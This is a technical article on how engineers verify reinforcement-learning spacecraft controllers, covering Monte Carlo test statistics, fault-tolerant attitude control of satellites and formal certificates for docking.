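Mission planners know little about an asteroid's gravity and rotation until a spacecraft arrives, and they usually spend several months measuring both before letting it approach the surface. A learned controller that could cope with an unfamiliar asteroid would shorten this wait. Designers cannot test the controller on the real asteroid beforehand, so nearly all the evidence that it works comes from Monte Carlo simulation campaigns. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and on how the team chose the simulated conditions.

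### Widening the test ranges

In *Seeker Based Adaptive Guidance via Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019) trained a policy to steer a simulated spacecraft of 450 to 500 kg from about 1 km away to a point 10 m above its landing site. A camera and a laser rangefinder track a light at the site, and every six seconds the policy converts their readings into on/off commands for twelve thrusters. The network has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, so the policy can respond to a weak thruster that no sensor detects, even though its weights are fixed after training.

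Each run sampled a new asteroid, with semi-axes of 150 to 300 m and a density of 500 to 5,000 kg/m³, along with a new starting state and new spacecraft errors. In half of the runs, one randomly chosen thruster lost up to half its thrust. A landing counted as good if the spacecraft ended within 1 m of its target, moving slower than 10 cm/s and turning at less than 0.025 rad/s about every axis.

Of 5,000 runs, 99.78% succeeded and 11 failed, all narrowly. The largest position error in the campaign was 20 cm, well within the limit, and the highest final speed was 11 cm/s.

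Gaudet and colleagues then widened several ranges:

| Operating condition | First test range | Widened range |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measured distance and angle to the site | up to 5% | up to 10% |
| Error in measured attitude and rate of turn | 5% | 10% |
| Thrust of the weakened thruster | 50–100% of normal | 40–100% of normal |
| Shift of the centre of mass | up to 10 cm | up to 20 cm |

Gaudet and colleagues also increased the asteroid's spin rate, but the paper gives the new value as 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ rad/s, which is lower than the original maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁴ rad/s. One of the two is probably a misprint. In the worst of the tests with widened ranges, 99.5% of landings still met the limits. They mention no retraining, so parts of these ranges were outside the policy's training distribution.

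The tests also showed the limits of the operating envelope. When the weakened thruster was below 40%, the spacecraft lacked the thrust to counter the forces from the asteroid's rotation. At the increased spin rate, countering the strongest force already took 93% of the available thrust. A better policy would help little beyond these points, because the thrusters are the main limit.

### Copying optimal trajectories or learning by trial and error

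Engineers can also train a landing network by behavioural cloning instead of RL. A computer on the ground first calculates many fuel-optimal trajectories, and the network learns to copy the thrust they prescribe in each state. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, compared the two methods at ESA on four test problems. Two were landings, one on the large asteroid Psyche and one on the comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. The cloned networks learned from 350,000 trajectories for Psyche and 240,000 for 67P. The RL networks were about the same size but learned from rewards alone.

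The Psyche "landing" ended 1 km above the surface. A run succeeded if the spacecraft was then within 2 km of its target and moving slower than 25 m/s. For 67P, the listed limits at the surface were 5 m from the target and 0.05 m/s.

In nominal conditions on Psyche, cloning came closer to the optimum. The final masses in the results imply that the optimal trajectory used about 14 kg of propellant, the cloned network 15 kg and the RL network 19 kg, though the paper's text gives a smaller difference. Holt and colleagues then added one kind of error at a time, with 200 runs for each:

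| Landing | Condition varied | Size of the error | Successful runs, cloning | Successful runs, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche | Starting position, velocity and mass | 165 m, 8.5 m/s, 10% | 22% | 100% |
| Psyche | Missed thrust | 1 minute at a time | 64.5% | 92.5% |
| Psyche | Estimated position and velocity | 25 m, 1 m/s | 82% | 100% |
| Psyche | Delivered thrust | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 67P | Starting position, velocity and mass | 4.5 km, 0.5 m/s, 5% | 100% | 100% |
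| 67P | Missed thrust | 5 minutes at a time | 19% | 96% |
| 67P | Estimated position and velocity | 5 m, 0.1 m/s | 0% | 74.5% |
| 67P | Delivered thrust | 5% | 100% | 100% |

RL did at least as well as cloning in every row. Both networks faced the same random draws, so luck cannot explain the differences, but their training can explain much of them. The RL networks had practised with random starting states and random changes to their own commands, which resemble the errors in the test. A cloned network learns only from example trajectories. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control*, explain that errors can carry the spacecraft into states those trajectories never covered, where control can become unstable. Engineers can add optimal trajectories from such states to the training data, but this takes more computation. The cloned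 networks might have scored much higher with them.

Two details of the 67P results also call for caution. The RL network's route took 11.6 hours instead of 15.5, so each landing had roughly eight missed-thrust events instead of ten. The cloned network missed its target by 102 m in nominal conditions, far outside the 5 m limit, yet succeeded in all 200 runs with varied starting states. Holt and colleagues do not explain this, and it is hard to see how both results can be true unless the campaign used a looser limit.

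### How much a clean campaign proves

The RL network for Psyche completed all 200 runs with varied starting states. Its true failure probability could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the probability of failure in each run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

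$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about $3/n$ for $n$ runs without a failure, or 1.5% for 200 runs and 3% for 100. The 3% figure is the limit mentioned earlier for the re-entry network that completed all 100 test missions. To show that the failure probability is below 0.1%, a team needs 2,995 runs without a failure.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular controller meets the bound. A controller whose failure probability exceeds the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

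Campaigns with failures also yield a bound. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, a paper from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and the engineering company ARES, find it by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\beta$$

for $p$, where $k$ is the number of failures and $\beta$ the accepted risk of passing a bad design. With $k=0$ and $\beta=0.05$ this reduces to the formula above. The 11 failures in 5,000 asteroid landings give an upper bound of about 0.36%, compared with an observed rate of 0.22%. For the widened ranges, the bound depends on the number of runs, which Gaudet and colleagues do not give. A success rate of 99.5% could mean 25 failures in 5,000 runs, with a bound of 0.7%, or one failure in 200, with a bound of 2.4%.

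NASA requirements often set $\beta$ at 10%. Hanson and Beard calculate that, at this value, showing a failure rate below 0.27% takes 852 runs with no failures, 1,440 with one, or 1,970 with two.

A strict test also rejects many good controllers. A policy that fails in 0.05% of runs, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A larger campaign that permits a few failures distinguishes good controllers from bad ones more reliably, but takes more computing time.

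The number of runs is usually manageable for software simulations, since many computers can share them. But in hardware tests that run in real time, a single test bench would need almost four years to complete 2,995 descents to 67P at 11.6 hours each.

### A weak region that 200 runs can miss

A low overall failure rate can hide a set of conditions in which the controller often fails. Suppose a landing policy handles fast-spinning asteroids and weak thrusters separately, but fails half the time when they occur together. Let the weak region consist of the fastest tenth of spin rates combined with the weakest tenth of thrusters. If spin and thrust are independent, 1% of all draws fall in this region. Let the policy fail in 0.1% of runs everywhere else. Then

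$$P_{\text{fail}}=0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.001\approx 0.6\%$$

and the chance that 200 runs show no failure is

$$(1-0.00599)^{200}\approx 30\%$$

In 13% of such campaigns, not a single run falls in the weak region. The 1.5% bound from a clean campaign would still be correct, since the true overall failure rate is 0.6%. But a spacecraft with a weak thruster at a fast-spinning asteroid would have a 50% chance of failing. Two hundred clean runs cannot rule out a region that holds 1.4% of the probability and where every landing fails.

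With 499 runs, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but they could learn little about the cause from one failure. A campaign of 5,000 runs would produce about 30 failures, about 25 of them in the weak region. An engineer who plotted the failures against spin rate and thrust would probably notice the cluster.

Real policies can have rare, severe failures of this kind. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019), in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, tested each of their landing policies 10,000 times. In a Mars landing with a weakened engine, one recurrent policy missed its target by 0.9 m on average and by 511 m at worst. The standard deviation was 6.4 m, so only one of the 10,000 runs could have missed by that much. A campaign of 200 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including such a miss. Two other policies, trained to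 use longer sequences of past observations, never missed by more than 1.3 m.

Average miss distance was also misleading in an asteroid landing where the policies received only laser altimeter readings. A policy without a recurrent layer missed by 8.4 m on average, slightly less than the 9.8 m of a recurrent one. But the non-recurrent policy's worst miss was 1,533 m, which left the lander farther from the target than it started, while the recurrent policy's worst miss was 37 m.

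In another Mars test, with biased position and velocity readings, a policy with an average miss of 0.6 m missed by about 184 m at least once. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that the policy may have done poorly in that test because it mistook the sensor error for a force on the lander and tried to correct for it.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound applies only to the distribution $p(c)$ from which the team drew the conditions. Suppose new telescope observations show that the target asteroid belongs to the fastest tenth. The weak region then contains 10% of the remaining possibilities instead of 1%, and the probability of failure rises from 0.6% to 5.1%, far above the 1.5% that 200 clean runs seemed to guarantee.

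Hanson and Beard distinguish between quantities that vary randomly from flight to flight and those that have one fixed value the engineers do not know. Sensor noise varies randomly, but a mission visits a particular asteroid, whose spin rate and density are fixed but unknown. The 99.78% success rate is an average over thousands of simulated asteroids, so the rate at the real one may be higher or lower. Repeated attempts would not average out this difference, because every landing there would face the same spin.

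For the same reason, a large number of runs can contain few independent draws. Ten random asteroids with 500 landings on each give 5,000 runs but only ten draws of the spin rate. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is among the fastest-spinning tenth of the asteroid population.

The bound also applies only to the simulator. Gaudet and colleagues trained their asteroid policy with the gravity of a sphere and tested it with that of an ellipsoid, which is good evidence that the policy does not depend on the simpler model. However, both models assume uniform density, and the simulated camera tracked its target perfectly. Holt and colleagues calculated gravity as if all of a body's mass lay at one point, even for 67P, which has two distinct lobes. Izzo and colleagues note that teams have limited knowledge of an asteroid's shape for most of a mission, so errors in this part of the model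 are likely. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) explicitly disclaims any match between its simplified simulator and a flight-qualified vehicle.

Finally, the team must fix the policy and the test plan before the runs begin. If 14 policies each fail in exactly 0.1% of runs, each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. The chance that at least one does so is 51%. A team that retrains after every failed test and reports only the final success raises its chance of passing in the same way. Extending a campaign whenever a failure appears has a similar effect. If the team adds the failed conditions to the training set, it also needs to draw new conditions for the next test.

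### Better ways to choose the runs

**Stratified sampling** divides the envelope into cells and draws a fixed number of runs from each. In the example, ten bands of spin rate and ten of thrust form 100 cells, each with 1% of the probability. Drawing two runs per cell gives 200 in total and guarantees that two fall in the weak region. The chance of a campaign without failures drops from 30% to 21%.

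The improvement is modest and depends on the engineers choosing the right two conditions. If they choose badly, the campaign is still about as good as a random one. They cannot divide all eight conditions instead, because ten bands for each would give 100 million cells.

**Importance sampling** draws more runs from conditions that engineers suspect are dangerous, then corrects for having done so. If the team draws from a different distribution $q(c)$, it estimates the failure probability as

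$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(\pi,c_i)\,\frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If half of the 200 runs come from the weak region, each failure there counts only 0.02, because the region normally contains 1% of the draws. The team can expect about 50 failures in the region instead of one. The standard error of the region's contribution to the failure rate falls from about 0.5 to 0.06 percentage points.

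This precision requires taking runs from the rest of the envelope, which receives about 100 instead of 198, so its own upper bound doubles to 3%. Each failure there counts as 1.98 failures. If $q(c)$ leaves out a dangerous region altogether, the estimate is too low and no number of runs will correct it.

The 2019 asteroid landings show how much the correction can matter. Weakening a thruster in half of all runs makes the test demanding, but real thrusters should fail far less often. Suppose the true probability is 1%. If all 11 failures occurred among the roughly 2,500 runs with a weakened thruster, the corrected failure rate is 0.0044%. If they all occurred with healthy thrusters, it is 0.44%, about a hundred times higher. Gaudet and colleagues do not report how many failures occurred in each group, so the published success rate is compatible with either figure.

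Importance sampling requires some idea of which conditions are dangerous. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to disturb a landing controller. In preliminary tests, this revealed weaknesses that random variation had missed. The section on searching for failures covers such methods.

Reporting by subregion would settle the thruster question. Dividing existing results takes almost no extra work, but each part contains fewer runs. Bounding the failure rate at 3% in each of the 100 cells takes 99 clean runs (runs without a failure) per cell, or 9,900 in total. Even then, each cell has a 5% risk of a wrong pass, so some wrong passes are likely across 100 cells. To keep the risk of any wrong pass at 5%, the team needs about 250 clean runs per cell, or 25,000 in total.

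**Varying $p(c)$ itself** addresses the conditions that are fixed but unknown. The team can recalculate the failure rate for several plausible distributions and report the highest. If a new distribution stays within the range already tested, the team can reweight the existing runs with the importance-sampling formula instead of running new simulations. The result then depends on fewer runs. For an asteroid known to be in the fastest tenth, only about 500 of 5,000 runs remain relevant, and even if all 500 succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.06%.

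Separate campaigns avoid this loss. For rockets, Hanson and Beard recommend defining a heavy, slow vehicle and a light, fast one, then running a full Monte Carlo campaign on each with only the remaining uncertainties drawn at random. They warn that a single campaign mixing all the uncertainties could hide a much lower success rate for one of these vehicles. An asteroid team could do the same with low and high values of spin and density. Showing a failure probability below 0.1% for each of the four combinations would take 2,995 runs without a failure per combination, or about 12,000 in total.

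## Satellites with faulty actuators: which conditions belong in the test

A simulation campaign covers only the conditions that engineers put into it. They can base an asteroid's range of densities on telescope observations and earlier missions. Faults are harder to set limits for, because a part can fail in several ways and to any degree. A reaction wheel may stop responding, lose power, develop more and more friction or report the wrong speed. *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained for an unresponsive wheel and lists wear and gradual degradation among the causes. A team verifying such a controller has to decide which faults are plausible, how severe they may become and how much weight to give each in the test.

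### Where the list of faults comes from

Component tests can give realistic values for early wear. Engineers can run a reaction wheel in a vacuum chamber for months and measure its friction and power consumption. These tests usually cover few units and often end before any of them fails. The motor's largest torque helps set the upper end of the friction range. Once friction equals that torque, the motor can no longer speed the wheel up, and more friction makes little further difference.

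In a failure-mode analysis, engineers go through the parts list, write down every way each component could fail, and trace the effect on the satellite. The analysis can include faults that have never occurred, but an approach that relies on expert knowledge can miss unforeseen anomalies, as Nagano and Schaub (2025) note in *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*.

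Flight records can reveal operational restrictions and some of the faults that nobody predicted. *LeLaR* (2025), for example, reports that several operational constraints limited the planned approach in orbital tests of a learned attitude controller. Flight records also give a rough idea of how often each fault occurs. Suppose a manufacturer's wheels have run for a total of 200 years in orbit without a failure. By the formula for clean campaigns, the failure rate could still be 1.5% per wheel per year. A satellite with four wheels would then have a 26% chance of losing at least one within five years. If most of the recorded wheels were young, wear could make the true figure even higher.

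### An Earth-observing satellite with a faulty wheel

*Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling* (Nagano and Schaub, 2025), a follow-up study at the University of Colorado Boulder, trained policies to schedule the work of a simulated 330 kg satellite. At each step, the policy picks one of 34 tasks: photograph one of the next 32 targets, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, or fire thrusters so that the wheels can slow down. A conventional controller, not the policy, then commands the wheels to turn the satellite. Each photograph earns a reward equal to the target's priority, between 0 and 1. A run lasts three 95-minute orbits but fails early if the battery runs empty or a wheel reaches its maximum speed.

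The satellite has three wheels along its main axes and a tilted fourth as a spare. Every fault affects one wheel from the start of the run. The last column of the table describes a baseline policy trained with small batteries and strong disturbing torques but without wheel faults.

| Fault | Effect on the wheel | Severities tested | Result for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable wheel | Spins freely, gives no control torque | Total failure | Most tasks failed |
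| Power limit | Turns more slowly | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 W | Far more failed runs at 0.01 W and below |
| Friction | Turns more slowly, uses more power | 10, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 times normal | More failed runs from 400 times |
| Encoder fault | Speed reading disappears or sticks | Off or stuck | Almost no effect |

The friction threshold, 400 times the normal 0.5 mN·m, equals the wheel's maximum torque of 0.2 N·m. With more friction than this, the wheel has effectively seized. Nagano and Schaub had found that a policy trained without faults performed about as well as normal with power limits above 5 W or friction below 100 times normal. Tests between these limits and the breakdown points are especially informative, because a better policy can make a difference there.

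### What training on faults changed

Nagano and Schaub compared the baseline with five policies that had met faults in training:

| Policy | Training runs without a fault | Training runs with a fault | Information about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% uncontrollable wheel | None |
| Recurrent | 50% | 50% uncontrollable wheel | None, but the network has a memory |
| Fault flag | 50% | 50% uncontrollable wheel | Whether a wheel is faulty |
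| Wheel number | 50% | 50% uncontrollable wheel | Which wheel is faulty |
| Mixed faults | 25% | 25% each of power limit, friction and encoder fault | Which wheel, but not the type or severity |

Each condition had 350 runs, 50 for each of seven target counts. A simple onboard rule forced the satellite to charge when the battery fell below 25% and to slow its wheels when any wheel exceeded 70% of its maximum speed. The baseline completed all 350 runs without a fault when it used this rule, and one run failed when it didn't.

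The uninformed policy survived wheel failures more often than the baseline but earned less reward, particularly on healthy satellites and with few targets. It had learned to charge more often, which helps a satellite that has trouble pointing at the Sun but wastes time otherwise. Memory should have helped the recurrent policy infer the fault from past observations, but it did not learn to charge effectively until about 30 million training steps, when training ended.

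Giving the policy information about the fault helped much more. Both informed policies improved reward and survival after a wheel failure, and the one that received the failed wheel's number earned more reward than the one that received a simple fault flag. Switching off the faulty wheel as soon as it failed and letting the baseline continue with the other three did nearly as well. The wheel-number policy earned more reward than this only when wheel 3 or 4 failed, and survived more often only when wheel 1 or 2 failed. Both the wheel-number policy and the switch-off method assume that the satellite detects the fault and identifies the right wheel.

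The mixed-faults policy generally outperformed the baseline under power limits and mild friction. At 400 and 1,000 times normal friction it did worse, with more failed runs when there were many targets. Under encoder faults it earned considerably more reward than the baseline and failed in 3 of 1,050 runs. Since encoder faults hardly affect this satellite, most of that gain cannot come from learning to handle them. Nagano and Schaub attribute the gain to the baseline being too cautious, even on healthy satellites, because it had trained with strong disturbance torques. Some of the gain under mild power and friction faults probably has the same cause.

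### Why a policy may neglect a rare fault

Nagano and Schaub warn that a policy trained on a mixture of faults may adapt to the frequent ones and neglect rare but critical ones. They did not test this by varying how often a fault appeared, but there is good reason to expect it, because training maximizes average reward and rare faults contribute little to that average.

Suppose a fault appears in a share $q$ of training runs. A change to the policy gains $g$ points in all other runs and loses $l$ points in the runs with the fault. The average score changes by

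$$\Delta\bar{J}=(1-q)\,g-q\,l$$

which is positive whenever

$$l<\frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

If the fault appears in $q=1\%$ of runs and a change to the policy gains $g=0.5$ points on a healthy satellite, the change raises the average score as long as it loses less than 49.5 points in the fault. For example, a policy that scores 90 on a healthy satellite and 60 with the fault averages 89.7. A policy that scores 90.5 when healthy and 12 with the fault averages slightly more, so training favours it. If the fault appears in 25% of runs, the same gain outweighs only losses below 1.5 points.

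The trade-off is sharpest when a policy cannot distinguish the fault from normal operation and so must act the same way in both. A policy that can detect which wheel has failed can act differently in each case without giving up reward on healthy satellites, but it still gets little training on a rare fault. If the fault occurs in 1% of runs and all runs are the same length, only 300,000 of 30 million training steps come from runs with the fault.

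A fault can also be rare because of how the simulator draws its severity. Nagano and Schaub trained with power limits from 0.001 to 10 W but do not state the distribution. If they drew the limits uniformly, only about 0.09% of the limits would be at or below 0.01 W, where satellites often fail. Such limits would occur in about one in 4,400 of all training runs, compared with one in 16 if they drew the logarithm uniformly. For friction, uniform draws would instead make severe faults more common, with 61% of friction runs at 400 times normal or above, compared with 20% for logarithmic draws. Severe friction was therefore fairly common in training under either method, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain the policy's poor results there.

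### How many test runs each fault should get

A test campaign that draws faults only as often as they occur gives too few runs to rare faults. A fault with a 1% chance of occurring appears in about 30 of 3,000 runs. Even if all 30 succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure given that fault is 9.5%. If 270 runs are moved from other conditions to the fault and there are still no failures, this bound falls to 1%, while the bound for all other conditions rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

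The consequences of a failure should also affect the number of runs. If condition $i$ has probability $p_i$, a failure in it costs $C_i$, and all $n_i$ test runs succeed, the expected loss could still be about $3p_iC_i/n_i$. For a fixed total number of runs, the sum of these possible losses is smallest when

$$n_i\propto\sqrt{p_i\,C_i}$$

Suppose a scheduling failure on a healthy satellite loses one day of images, but a failure after a wheel fault loses the whole satellite, which is worth 1,000 days of images. If the fault has a 1% probability, about 76% of the test runs should include it.

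How much each failure matters is a matter of judgement, and so are many of the probabilities. A team should therefore report the failure rate for each fault separately. If it also needs an overall rate, it should weight the separate rates by realistic fault frequencies, as in importance sampling. It can choose the mix of faults for training separately. In most of the Colorado mixes, for example, half of the runs contained a dead wheel, far more than any operator would expect in orbit.

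### Pointing with two wheels instead of three

Small satellites often have no spare reaction wheel. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) at the Italian company Argotec trained controllers for ArgoMoon, a 30 by 20 by 10 cm satellite with three wheels. When one wheel fails, the satellite can produce torque about only two of its three axes (it is "underactuated"). The team therefore relaxed the task so that, after a failure, the satellite only has to point one chosen axis, such as that of an antenna, at its target, rather than control its full orientation. They trained one controller for the healthy satellite and nine for wheel failures, one for each combination of failed wheel and chosen axis.

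Three of the nine cases are fairly easy. If the wheel for the x axis fails, the satellite can still point its x axis anywhere by turning about y and z. To point the y axis, it may also need to turn about x, which it can do only by combining other turns. El Hariry and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees) for the three easy cases and 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) for the other six. They give convergence times of 73 to 143 s for the easy cases and 987 to 1,511 s for the others. But no run lasted over 800 s, so these figures are probably counts of half-second steps, which would make them about 36 to 71 s and 490 to 760 s. A test plan therefore needs a separate requirement for each fault. A limit of 0.01 radians for every case would reject six controllers that might still save a mission, while 0.05 would be too lenient for a healthy satellite.

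The team simulated 10,000 manoeuvres with each controller, all starting 144 to 180 degrees off target. They plotted the average error over time and a worst-case curve showing the largest error in any run at each moment. An average curve could easily hide one bad manoeuvre in 10,000, as the average miss distance did in the Mars landings. With three working wheels, the worst-case curve converged to 0.01 radians in less than 100 s. By the earlier formula, 10,000 successes put the failure probability below 0.03% in the simulated conditions.

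These conditions were narrow, however. The wheels started at rest, the failed wheel produced no torque from the beginning, and the software used the controller trained for that failure. A wheel that fails during a turn leaves the satellite rotating and the other wheels spinning, a starting state that none of the 10,000 runs included.

El Hariry and colleagues also ran tens of hardware-in-the-loop manoeuvres, with ArgoMoon's onboard computer and attitude control system connected to a real-time simulation of its motion. The controllers steered towards their targets despite delays, which the team attributes to training with random delays of 0.5 to 1 s. They show two manoeuvres in detail, one with all wheels working and one with the x wheel failed, but report no success rate, so the tests are better evidence about timing and interfaces than about reliability. Even 50 successes would mean only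 five for each of the ten controllers, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure probability of 45%.

### Several faults at once, and faults that begin mid-manoeuvre

Real faults can overlap and begin at any time, though single faults at the start of a run are the easiest to simulate. AVS Lab's *Fault Environment Example*, written for the simulator used in the Colorado study, already lets users choose when a fault begins and whether it affects one wheel or all four.

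In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) tested a policy on a simulated floating platform with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. A thruster could lose part of its thrust, stop working or jam open. During training, the critic, which estimates future rewards, received the true condition of every thruster, but the policy did not. The policy reached its target in every run with one faulty thruster, so a test limited to single faults would have found no failures. With four faulty thrusters, it succeeded in only 70.2% of runs, and in 64.7% when the faults began a quarter of the way through the run.

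The policy's success also depended on the type of fault. With four faults of the same kind, it succeeded in 96.2% of runs with partial losses, 72.7% with jammed thrusters and 52.2% with dead ones. As in the Colorado study, memory alone was not enough. Recurrent policies trained on the same faults without the additional information succeeded in at most 4% of runs with four faults. The simulator models motion in only two dimensions, so these percentages may not carry over to a real satellite.

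Sensor faults can coincide with actuator faults. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) simulates a satellite in which one wheel falls to half its effectiveness after 10 s and another to a quarter after 20 s. Errors in the roll and pitch sensors begin at 15 and 20 s, so all four faults are present from 20 s until the first wheel recovers at 35 s. The study is about fault identification, not RL, but engineers could use the same sequence to test a learned controller.

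Testing only the mildest and most severe faults would be risky. In *Prior Policy Guided Dual-Agent Coordinated Manipulation Planning of Spacecraft-Manipulator System* (2026), the pointing error of a spacecraft with a robotic arm fell at first as the arm's actuators weakened, then rose once they had lost more than 20% of their efficiency. Four wheels with four fault types already give 16 single faults and 96 pairs, before engineers choose any severities or starting times. The section on searching for failures covers combinatorial testing, which shortens such lists.

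### When the envelope becomes too wide

Some faults leave any controller with little chance of completing the task, so training and testing for every imaginable fault may not be enough. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also trained a policy that was always given the exact condition of every thruster, and it still failed in 17.6% of runs with four faults. If no controller can complete the task in some conditions, it is more useful to require the satellite to enter a safe mode and wait for instructions.

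A wide training range can also make a policy too cautious. In *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2025) trained 114 policies for a satellite that scans the Earth, some with up to 60% less battery capacity and much stronger disturbance torques. They also compared a narrow range of starting states with a wide one. In the wide range, the battery could start anywhere from empty to full and the wheels at any speed up to their maximum. At the edges of that range, the satellite fails almost immediately whatever the policy does.

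Starting from the wide range reduced failures but in many cases also reduced the reward, and Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub call the resulting policies "overly conservative". The reward tended to fall most for policies also trained with the harshest battery and torque conditions. The researchers suggest that training may have become too hard for these policies. But for policies trained with a normal battery and normal torques, the wide range improved both survival and reward when training runs were long.

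The best policy overall was trained with harsh battery and torque conditions but the narrow starting range. On a degraded satellite, it scanned for 88% of the test on average and survived 352 of 355 orbits. The best policy trained with a normal battery and normal torques scanned for 75% and survived 313 orbits. Widening the range for one condition may therefore help while widening another hurts, so a team has to find the right combination by experiment. The training ranges need not match the operating envelope, but the final tests have to cover all of it.

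Retraining the controller when conditions change is an alternative to designing for a very wide envelope. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory Mission* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes a scheduler that the mission has used from its outset. A full training cycle takes less than six hours, so the team can retrain on demand instead of relying on one robust policy. This works well when a part degrades slowly and operators can replace the schedule. A sudden wheel failure leaves less time. Six hours is nearly four orbits of the Colorado satellite, and many of its simulated runs with a dead wheel failed within three orbits. The team also has to test each retrained policy before using it.

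## Docking: what a mathematical proof covers

A simulation campaign samples conditions, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a controller meets a requirement in every state of a region. Two papers with the same first author, Udayan Mandal of Stanford University, apply formal verification to a spacecraft that docks under the control of an RL-trained network. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proves that the spacecraft reaches its target without breaking a speed limit. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) proves a weaker property over a larger area. Both proofs cover infinitely many positions and speeds, but only one mass and one thruster strength.

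### A docking problem with four numbers

In the benchmark that both teams used, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another one, which stays at the origin of the coordinate system. The motion is two-dimensional and ignores rotation, so the state consists of four numbers: the position $(x, y)$ and the velocity $(\dot{x},\dot{y})$. At each time step the policy chooses two thrust forces, $F_x$ and $F_y$, each between −1 and 1 N. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two objects close together in orbit, give the accelerations:

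$$\ddot{x}=2n\dot{y}+3n^{2}x+\frac{F_x}{m},\qquad \ddot{y}=-2n\dot{x}+\frac{F_y}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the mass and $n=0.001027$ radians per second is the orbital rate, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The orbital terms are small at these short distances. For a spacecraft 10 m away moving at 0.2 m/s, full thrust on one axis produces nearly 200 times as much acceleration as the orbital terms do.

The speed limit tightens as the spacecraft approaches:

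$$\sqrt{\dot{x}^{2}+\dot{y}^{2}}\;\leq\;0.2+2n\sqrt{x^{2}+y^{2}}$$

This permits a speed of 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m and 0.20 m/s at the target. The benchmark's goal is a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. For the proofs, both teams replaced it with a square that reaches 0.35 m from the centre along each axis. The square fits inside the circle, and its straight edges are easier for the proof software to handle.

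In the certificate study, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes by ordinary RL and simulated each from 4,000 random starting positions. Learning to dock was easier than learning to keep to the speed limit, and network size was a poor guide to safety. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 4 neurons always kept to the limit but docked in only 10%. The network with two layers of 64 did both in every run, but safety fell to 92% with two layers of 200.

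### A function that falls at every step

A certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state, somewhat like height on a landscape. If $V$ has certain properties, the controlled spacecraft must move downhill until it reaches the goal, and the unsafe states are too high for it to reach. Let $f(x,\pi(x))$ be the next state when the spacecraft is in state $x$ and follows policy $\pi$. For chosen numbers $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$, the certificate must satisfy three conditions:

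1. $V(x)\leq\beta$ in every starting state.
2. $V(x)\geq\alpha$ in every unsafe state.
3. $V(x)-V(f(x,\pi(x)))\geq\varepsilon$ in every state outside the goal where $V(x)\leq\beta$.

The value of $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so it never rises to $\alpha$, where the unsafe states begin. Because $V$ can't fall below $\psi$, the spacecraft must reach the goal within $(\beta-\psi)/\varepsilon$ steps.

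Suppose a spacecraft moves along a line and its controller halves the distance to the target at each step. It starts within 10 m of the target, the goal is to get within 0.35 m, and anything beyond 12 m is unsafe. Take $V=|x|/10$, where $x$ is the spacecraft's position relative to the target. Starting states then have values up to $\beta=1$, and unsafe states have values of at least $\alpha=1.2$. Each step lowers $V$ by $|x|/20$, which is at least 0.0175 outside the goal. All three conditions hold, so the spacecraft must arrive within $1/0.0175\approx 57$ steps. It actually needs at most five, so the time limit from a certificate can be very loose.

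The third condition also rules out a controller that stays safe by never docking. A certificate for safety alone, usually called a barrier function, would still hold for a spacecraft that waits outside the goal indefinitely.

### How software checks infinitely many states

Nobody knows a suitable $V$ for the docking problem in advance, so Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network, the certificate, to serve as $V$. The policy has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each (562 parameters), and the certificate has two of 30 neurons each (1,111 parameters).

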